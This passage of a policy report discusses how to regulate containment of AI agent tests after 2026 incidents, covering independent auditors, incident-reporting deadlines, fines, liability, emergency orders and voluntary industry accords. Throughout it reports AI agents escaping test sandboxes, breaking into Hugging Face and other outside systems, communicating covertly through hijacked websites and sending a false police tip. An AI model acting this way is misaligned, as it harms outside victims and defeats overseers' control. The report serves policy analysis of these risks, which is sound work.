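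Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem, because an evaluator that depends on the company for access and for permission to publish can lose both by antagonizing it. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research* page. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

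The usual remedy for auditors' dependence on developers' fees is a levy. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose and pay the auditor. Rotating auditors every few years would keep them from growing too close to the developer. A legal right of access is just as important, because it would prevent a company from responding to an unwelcome finding by ending the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifiers, but it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the licensed organisations are independent of the industry.

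Few people are qualified to check compliance, and the laboratories hire them. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Developers may make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets.

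The shortage of specialists is probably less severe for containment than for AI safety in general. Checking whether a network is closed is ordinary security work that many firms already do for banks and power companies. Judging whether a model is deceptive takes rarer skills, and so does attacking a sandbox as cleverly as the newest model would. A regulator could therefore start configuration checks soon and phase in attack tests as more specialists become available.

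Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a published description of a sandbox flaw could help thieves or teach a future model how to escape. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end. Other restrictions go further. A contract that Reuters saw can stop an evaluator from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent, even though outsiders may need that information to judge the risk.

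A rule could give the regulator the full report at once and the public a redacted version later. The evaluator would state what kind of material was removed and whether removing it changes the conclusion. Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo already contain versions of this, so developers would find it hard to argue that it is unworkable.

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

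New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives 15 days. Which deadline is better depends on what the report is for. If the clock had started at the alert that led OpenAI to its agents, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 22 July, when the company knew roughly what had happened, and a 15-day deadline on 3 August. Neither would have produced an explanation of the cause, because METR did not publish its findings about why the agents acted as they did until 26 August.

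A 72-hour deadline is more useful than a 15-day one to anyone who has to react. Over 15 days, attackers can do more damage with stolen credentials, and other developers may be running the same faulty test. Even 72 hours is too long for the victims, who should hear from the developer as soon as it knows who they are.

What triggers the reporting deadline may matter more than how long the deadline is. In New York and Illinois, unlike in California, the deadline can start once a developer has facts that give it reason to believe an incident occurred. A regulator could argue that an alarm in the developer's own system is such a fact, even if staff dismissed it. That would encourage developers to follow up alarms promptly.

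Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, where fast reporting would hamper the response, and a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for it. They also list questions that a useful report would answer, including what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from public versions, and whether any harm is continuing. A two-stage rule based on their proposal could read:

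> (1) Within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a containment incident occurred, the operator must tell the regulator what the agent did, whether it has stopped, and which outside systems or people it affected. The operator must notify those affected without delay. (2) Within 30 days, the operator must report how the environment was built; the agent's task, prompts and incentives; which safeguards were off; any earlier warnings; how long detection and response took; what caused the incident; what has changed; and what remains unknown.

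The first notice is short enough for engineers to write while they are still containing the problem. The 30-day deadline for the second is a compromise, and a complicated case would need an update. Both would be confidential at first, but the regulator should be able to warn other developers and potential victims. California already allows its agencies to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

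People other than developers should also be able to report incidents. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, an expert group commissioned by Newsom recommended in 2025 that developers be required to report and that users be able to do so voluntarily, in a government system similar to those in aviation and health care. Such a system should also accept reports from victims and bystanders. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems before OpenAI did, and a regulator that received both companies' reports could have compared them.

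### Investigation after an incident

A company's report on its own incident will reflect its understanding of events, and perhaps its legal interests. On 30 July 2026 a coalition of AI policy and safety organisations asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors, MeriTalk reports. The most detailed outside account so far came instead from METR and Redwood, at OpenAI's invitation.

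In that investigation, the researchers' access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company at first gave the three researchers only two days on site, then invited them twice more, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, later admitted that good methods were lacking for understanding the activity of many cooperating agents. More time would have let the researchers check more of their AI agents' analysis by hand, but it would not have supplied those methods.

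Arnold and Llerena recommend that authorities have investigative powers, since they often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. After a containment incident, investigators would need the power to order the company to preserve its logs, to copy the test environment before anyone repairs it, and to interview staff without a manager present. They should also decide which period to examine, a choice that OpenAI made for METR's team.

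The investigators should not belong to the office that approved the sandbox, because they may have to conclude that that office's inspection was poor. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, to encourage candour. A similar protection for AI incidents would make engineers more willing to explain their mistakes, but victims would have to prove their cases from other evidence.

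## Penalties, liability and orders to stop

Inspectors can establish that a developer left a test environment open, but whether the developer takes more care next time depends largely on the consequences. These can be a fine, a damages claim or an order to stop work. Most of the American proposals of 2026 contain at least one of these, but few would penalise a developer simply for letting an agent out of a test.

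### When carelessness is cheaper

A company that weighs costs will contain its tests properly if

*p* × *F* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that a regulator detects and punishes a violation, *F* is the fine, and *S* is what the company saves through weak containment. The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment famous in 1968.

Suppose loose containment saves a developer $20 million a year in staff, computing and delay. If the developer has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million to outweigh the saving. That threshold rises to $2 billion if the chance is 1% and falls to $40 million if it is 50%. Better detection therefore allows smaller fines to deter developers, and courts are more willing to impose moderate fines than ruinous ones.

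The calculation is different for cheap precautions. Checking from inside a sandbox whether the internet is reachable might take $1,000 of an engineer's time. Even with a 1% chance of detection, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000, ten times the saving. A fine of that size is enough to make a developer check its connections, but far too small to make it pay for independent attackers or live monitoring.

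The formula assumes someone compares the costs. At Irregular, the developers believed the sandboxes were offline, so they did not knowingly choose the cheaper option. A fine cannot deter a mistake directly, but it gives managers a reason to pay for checks that catch mistakes. Developers also bear some losses after an escape, such as delayed training runs, so the fine can be smaller.

### What the fines amount to

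In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. The figure is unconfirmed.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Compared with revenue of $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.5% of one day's revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.5% to 1.6% of one day's revenue |
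| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% of revenue while the violation lasts |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5% of revenue while the violation lasts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million per day | 1% of revenue while the violation lasts |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million per day | 10% of revenue while the violation lasts |
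| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue |

If the chance of detection were 1%, only the European maximum fine would outweigh the $20 million saving, and barely. That maximum would in practice be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover.

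Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasts 90 days could cost a developer $90 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of detection were 50%. But the fine for a faulty sandbox that exists only for a three-day test would be just $3 million. If each run counted as a separate violation instead, 1,000 runs in one faulty sandbox could lead to a fine of $1 billion. A drafter should therefore specify whether the law counts violations by day, run or environment.

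A more basic problem is that neither of two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives makes an escape itself a violation. The FRONTIER Act, in the version introduced in the House, fines developers for breaking its rules on reporting, audits and safety frameworks. The AI Kill Switch Act fines them for lacking a way to shut a system down, failing to report an incident or defying an order. A developer whose framework promised isolation could be fined for breaking that promise, as in California, but a developer that made no such promise could not be fined for the escape.

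Fines can also discourage developers from searching their own records. Suppose a developer finds an old intrusion that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering, and the fine for a concealed intrusion is $200 million. The expected cost of keeping quiet is then $20 million, so the developer has a financial reason to report only if the fine for a reported intrusion is lower. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider voluntary disclosure and good faith when setting a fine. It also forgives trivial or technical violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery. The FRONTIER Act lists no such factors for its fines.

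A penalty clause for the containment standard could read:

> (1) The maximum penalty for violating the containment standard is 3% of the operator's worldwide revenue in the previous year or $1 million, whichever is higher. All runs in the same faulty environment count as one violation. (2) In setting the amount, the court must consider what the operator saved, how likely the violation was to be detected, and the harm to outsiders. (3) If the operator discovers the violation itself and reports it promptly, the penalty may not exceed one-tenth of the amount otherwise due. (4) Knowingly concealing a containment incident is a separate violation.

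The discount in paragraph 3 matches the 10% chance of discovery in the example. If outsiders were more likely to find out, a smaller discount would be enough. A university would rarely deserve a penalty near the $1 million maximum, and paragraph 2 lets a court consider how little it saved.

### What a breached outsider has to prove

Fines go to the government, so a third party must sue to recover its losses if an agent enters its systems. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI's own account of the dismissed alarm and the quick restart would help prove a lack of care. Recovering the loss may be harder, because it is probably purely financial and many state courts restrict negligence claims for such losses.

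OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability prevents a victim from proving causation. OpenAI's argument is especially weak for a hacking test, since testers run one to see whether the model can attack a computer. California's AB 316 already rules out the defence that an AI system acted on its own. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or claim that they took ordinary care.

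Two other kinds of claim fit the July breach poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but they have to show that the access was intentional, and the statute excludes claims for negligently designed software. Product liability covers defects in things a company sells or distributes. Courts have begun to apply it to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a court let a claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products in federal law, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. But OpenAI never sold the prototype that did most of the damage, so a court might not treat it as a product.

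### The two liability bills

In October 2026 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the operator or the developer.

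This would remove the main obstacle under current law, which is that nobody at the developers appears to have intended the break-ins. A developer that runs a hacking evaluation has reason to know that its model may be able to hack, so a case would turn on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would find it hardest to show that its safeguards were reasonable after it restarted its tests on 7 July. In the tests at Irregular, the contractor could be liable for failing to check the connection only if a court considered the failure reckless, and the developer only if a court considered it unreasonable.

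It is unclear whether a developer that deliberately removes classifiers for these tests still has "reasonable safeguards". A prosecutor could argue that the removal is unreasonable in itself, and the developer would reply that the sandbox is the safeguard. A statutory containment standard would largely settle this dispute, because a developer could show in court that it had met the standard.

Hawley argues that developers would pay more attention to how they build and train their agents if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he is at odds with the White House and much of his party. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship may therefore overstate its Republican support.

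*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. How much it would help a company like Hugging Face depends on which legal requirements it relaxes. The most useful change would be to let the company recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Removing the need to prove carelessness would achieve little if a court still refused to compensate that loss.

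### Strict liability or negligence

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing if an agent escapes containment and causes harm, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between the two a core dispute.

The choice between negligence and strict liability makes little difference for a misconfigured sandbox, because failing to check a connection is probably careless anyway. It matters more for unknown flaws. OpenAI could plausibly say that its first escape, in May, happened despite reasonable care, and under negligence law it might then owe nothing. Strict liability would make it pay and give it a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no court would think to demand. Victims would also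 need less access to the developer's logs, because they would not have to prove carelessness.

The drawback is that strict liability makes even careful tests more expensive, and the public benefits from tests. A rough calculation suggests the added cost would usually be small. If each of Anthropic's six runs had caused $500,000 in harm, full compensation would have cost $3 million across 141,006 runs, or about $21 per run. That would stop few tests, but it would not pay for much containment either. If victims recovered only a tenth of the harm because most never noticed the intrusion, the cost would fall to about $2 per run. A single $1 billion disaster over the same number of runs would add about $7,100 to the cost of each.

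The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed strict liability for catastrophic harm only. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and all frontier developers in the chain would be jointly liable. This would address the billion-dollar case but would not help Hugging Face. The group's alternative, a product-liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. One large provider's terms, for example, make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A developer could try to use similar terms to shift the cost of an escape onto a small evaluator, which might be unable to pay.

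Negligence liability with a clear containment standard seems sufficient for most tests. In many American states, breaking a safety statute is proof or evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim. A containment law could make this rule explicit, so that a company whose systems were breached would only have to show that the test's connection was open and that the company suffered a loss. Strict liability is easier to justify for the most dangerous runs, where even a careful operator may miss a flaw.

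### Emergency orders in the House bills

An order can stop a test while it is still dangerous, whereas a fine or a judgment comes after the harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, such as a ban on tests that lack a particular safeguard. It would normally also apply to modified versions, so a company could not evade it by fine-tuning the model.

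The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Unless there was no time, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until it became final, so a company might have to stop for several weeks before a judge considered whether the order was justified. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison, which may worry executives more than a fine that the company pays.

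The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, including a shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Most kinds of covered incident do not require any damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators.

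A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet or disabled, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The power to disconnect or disable systems would be useful against an escaped agent, but the bill is unlikely to pass because it would also ban superintelligence.

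### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

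The power to demand proof could be more useful for containment than the power to block a release, because an official could ask, before anything has gone wrong, how a developer knows that its sandboxes are closed. But the duty to provide proof would cover only catastrophic risks, and Cruz has described the talks in terms of biological and nuclear threats. The Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, so the negotiators may have to start again on different terms.

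Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order. It could do so only if the model was likely to cause a disaster soon, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

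The two texts set nearly the same threshold for harm and differ mainly in whether a judge decides before the order or reviews it afterwards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as AFP also reports. But its concern goes beyond self-interest, because an official could use emergency powers against a company that had fallen out of favour, and three weeks without its best products is expensive. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, so requiring a judge's approval first need not cause a dangerous delay if the government has its evidence ready.

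Both texts would also limit the government's current powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

### Which powers would have worked in July

The table assumes that each proposal had already been law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

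| Proposal | What the government would have needed to show | Usable in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Arguable, at least for a provisional order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside structured testing | Only if the exemption ended when the agents left the test |
| Senate proposal | A model too unsafe to release | Not against the prototype, which OpenAI did not plan to release |
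| Anthropic's draft | Nearly the same risk as in the FRONTIER Act, to a judge's satisfaction | Doubtful |

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That does not rule out an order, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft refer to the risk of such harm, not harm already done. The government could have argued that agents able to take over part of one company's infrastructure might do the same to a hospital network or a bank. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were looking for test solutions and had caused limited damage. Under Anthropic's draft, it could also have disputed whether an internal test counts as "use".

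Timing is a bigger obstacle to such orders than any of these thresholds. An order on 5 July to keep testing suspended would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but only OpenAI knew then that its package server had been taken over. The government could not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the breach ended. An order then could have stopped further tests, but OpenAI was already under heavy pressure to stop them itself. The draft standard's duty to halt automatically after any sign that a barrier has been defeated would have applied two weeks earlier, without any official having to act.

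### California's lawsuit and the FTC inquiry

In the most prominent enforcement action so far, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. States have used this doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. The doctrine suits a case like this in some ways, because the state does not have to show that the events meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and a court can order the company to change its practices. But applying it to AI tests is new, and OpenAI can argue that attacks on particular companies' computers do not interfere with a right of the general public.

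The lawsuit could matter beyond California. If the court ordered specific containment measures, other developers would probably compare their own practices with them. The FRONTIER Act would still allow such a case, because it preserves state laws that apply to everyone, not just AI developers. More states may bring similar cases, since Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, as Lau and colleagues report.

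An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that told customers its tests were isolated, without having checked, might have deceived them. It would be harder to show that an escape was unfair to consumers if the only victims were other companies. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can impose an order, typically lasting 20 years, and fine the company for breaking it. Its data-security orders have often required a written security programme and regular outside assessments. Such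 an order could bind a developer to a containment standard long before Congress set one for the industry.

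## Developers' objections and the voluntary alternative

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the best-documented incidents of 2026, both ask Congress to regulate them. This is a reversal for OpenAI. When Axios (2025) interviewed its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, in March 2025, the leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against.

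Lehane proposes common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, but no rule on test environments. His closest proposal to a containment rule is a duty to notify victims. A developer would have to send prompt written notice when its model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The duty has no exemption for tests and would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but not the most serious attempt in AISI's test, because the volunteer refused the malicious code. It would also apply only after an agent had reached someone else's systems.

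The objections to any binding rule are that companies are already fixing the problem, that compliance would slow research and help foreign rivals, and that law cannot keep up with the technology. Other objections concern particular terms, mainly whether federal law should override state law and whether the rules would hurt small firms and open-weight developers. The Trump administration now resists binding rules more than OpenAI or Anthropic do. In February the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, Broadband Breakfast reports. In September American officials pressed other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI, according to Axios.

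### What the voluntary measures have achieved

ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House, after which he told reporters on 29 September, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." Companies had begun making such promises in July. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI, in its first announcement about Hugging Face, said it was strengthening "containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices". The table compares the main measures.

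| Measure | Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Incidents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tighter controls, from July | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Hardly, since none of its outside assessors examines whether its sandboxes are closed | An agent escaped on 20 September |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Two weeks without some of its training | No | As above |
| Anthropic's pauses and new rules, July and August | No outside hacking tests of unreleased models until new safeguards were ready | Not at the time; METR's researchers have had broad access since October | Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, which may be older |
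| Open Secure AI Alliance, 27 July | Shared open-source security tools | Yes, where members publish the code | Not a fair test, because the developers involved are not listed as partners |
| White House accord, 29 September | Controls that stop models from hacking in unintended ways | Only through an auditor working with the company | Too early to judge |

OpenAI's detection became much faster. In July the company took 11 days to notice that its agents were back online, while in September, by its own account, its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. But the barrier still failed two months after the promise to strengthen it, because of an ordinary error in the network settings.

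OpenAI was also slow to tell the public about other incidents. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters report, says the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. In the spring they had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board. OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks without making it public. Judging voluntary measures by the number of announced incidents therefore means relying on the companies to announce them.

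The pauses are better evidence of good faith, because the companies lost time by them. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But Reuters reports that Anthropic announced these pauses on 31 August, after it had already resumed the outside tests. No outsider could verify which work had stopped or decide whether it was safe to restart. A company deciding alone can get this badly wrong, as OpenAI did when it restarted prematurely in early July.

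Anthropic's changes included tighter containment and monitoring and new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company also blamed the models' behaviour, particularly their motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a capture-the-flag exercise that is deliberately misconfigured and has no solution within the rules, to see whether a model will break them. The test is sensible, but Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour remains hard to identify before release. If a company that knows its models this well can miss the problem, an outside auditor might miss it too. That is a reason to rely more on containment and less on predictions of the model's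 behaviour.

The Open Secure AI Alliance helps organisations defend themselves against an agent that has escaped, but its announcement makes no promise about how members will run their own tests. B360's *Tech giants launch open-source AI security alliance after attack* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many AI models run on, launched the alliance with more than 30 other companies after the Hugging Face breach. The members share tools such as a standard for verifying an agent's identity and software that uses several agents to find exploitable bugs. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 inaugural partners, including Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the four developers whose models attacked outsiders in 2026.

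Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded to the launch in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, saying the breach should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". The criticism is fair if anyone offers the alliance as a substitute. In its announcement, the alliance asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but it does not argue against supervising dangerous tests.

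### The White House accord

The accord comes closer to a containment rule than anything else the industry has signed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, reports that the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI committed their companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is a broad performance-based rule, with no threshold for damage and no exemption for tests. An escape like the one at Hugging Face would breach it, and so would an attack on a real company through a sandbox left online.

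The accord's weakness is in checking and disclosure. It provides for an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board to receive both sets of findings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. One company's auditor could therefore spend a month attacking the sandboxes while another's only reads a policy document, and both companies could say they had complied. The text quoted in these reports doesn't require the auditor to publish anything, or the company to notify a system's owner if the company's model has entered that system.

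Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". It is too early to tell whether the accord justifies that confidence. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic disclosed in October, doesn't count against the accord because the model sent it in July. An absence of reported incidents since September would also be weak evidence that the accord is working. Google's intrusions became public four months after they happened, so outsiders may not know until well into 2027 whether there were incidents in the autumn.

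The accord weakens the case against legislation in one respect. The signatories say they are committed to these controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and accept that turning them into law may eventually make sense. If they mean this, a law with the same content would add little to what they have already agreed to spend. It would mainly affect companies that did not sign, including evaluators such as Irregular.

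On 4 September, three state legislators proposed a stricter kind of voluntary agreement. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, called on the companies to negotiate a joint pact and have third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They do not regard such a pact as a replacement for government action. The accord signed later that month has no joint verification.

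### Critics who want more from the companies

AI Central argues that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face breach also wrote most of the response to it, and that the remedies they prefer would not change sandbox design. The essay quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Lehane's proposals support part of this criticism, because an independent assessor could approve a developer's safety framework without trying to break out of the developer's sandbox.

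On 16 September, 20 organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they ask Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also ask for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. They argue that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and OpenAI's late disclosures support this argument.

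But the letter doesn't mention test environments either, and neither does Public Citizen's statement, which calls for mandatory safety testing. A law that required more testing of dangerous abilities without requiring containment would create more runs from which an agent could escape. AISI's incident shows that this risk exists even when a government body runs the test, so taking standard-setting away from companies would not be enough unless the standards covered how tests are run.

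### Slower research and foreign rivals

Trade groups and officials usually express the speed objection in terms of national leadership. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said the proposal "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lehane still shares some of this concern and warns against a federal framework that would end up "driving innovation overseas".

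The objection has a sound basis, because containment takes time and an American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. But no developer appears to have published a measurement of how much stricter containment costs or how long it delays releases, so it is hard to weigh these burdens against the benefits. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate that live monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which leaves out staff time and delay.

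Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers is a poor measure of what it costs to contain tests. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that the effort to harden its defences took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, the reassignment costs about $75 million a year. Containing tests can account for only part of that sum, because the reassignment began in early April, before Anthropic knew about any of the intrusions, and covered reliability and privacy as well as security.

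A two-week pause takes up just under 4% of a year. As a rough estimate, stricter containment would save a research team time overall if it prevented one such pause a year and slowed the team by less than that. OpenAI's pause affected only some of its training, so the company as a whole would break even at a smaller slowdown. Quick measures, such as trying to reach the internet before each run, would almost certainly save time overall. Live monitoring and independent attackers might not, which is a reason to reserve them for the most dangerous models.

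Lehane himself answers the argument about rivals. "Strong safeguards are not a concession against innovation," he writes, because a technical lead is worth little if people don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. His company is under investigation, which gives it a reason to say this, and he offers no figures. But some other businesses appear to agree with him. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

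The objection about Chinese competition applies more to a power to block releases than to a containment rule. Blocking a release could keep an American model off the market while a Chinese competitor sells its own. A containment rule delays some work before release but does not limit what the finished model can do or who may buy it. Chinese developers also have trouble with sandboxes, as Kimi K3 showed, so careless testing is not obviously an advantage for them.

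Developers may still face regulation without legislation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites the June export control order, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. In Bullock's account, the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, without due process for the company. Whether or not the order was justified, a company that wants to plan ahead would be better off with a published standard than with another such order.

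### One federal rule or many state rules

In May, CCIA's Kyle Sepe wrote to Connecticut's governor asking him to veto a broad AI bill that "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but the governor signed it. On the cost of such fragmentation, Broadband Breakfast also reports that CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

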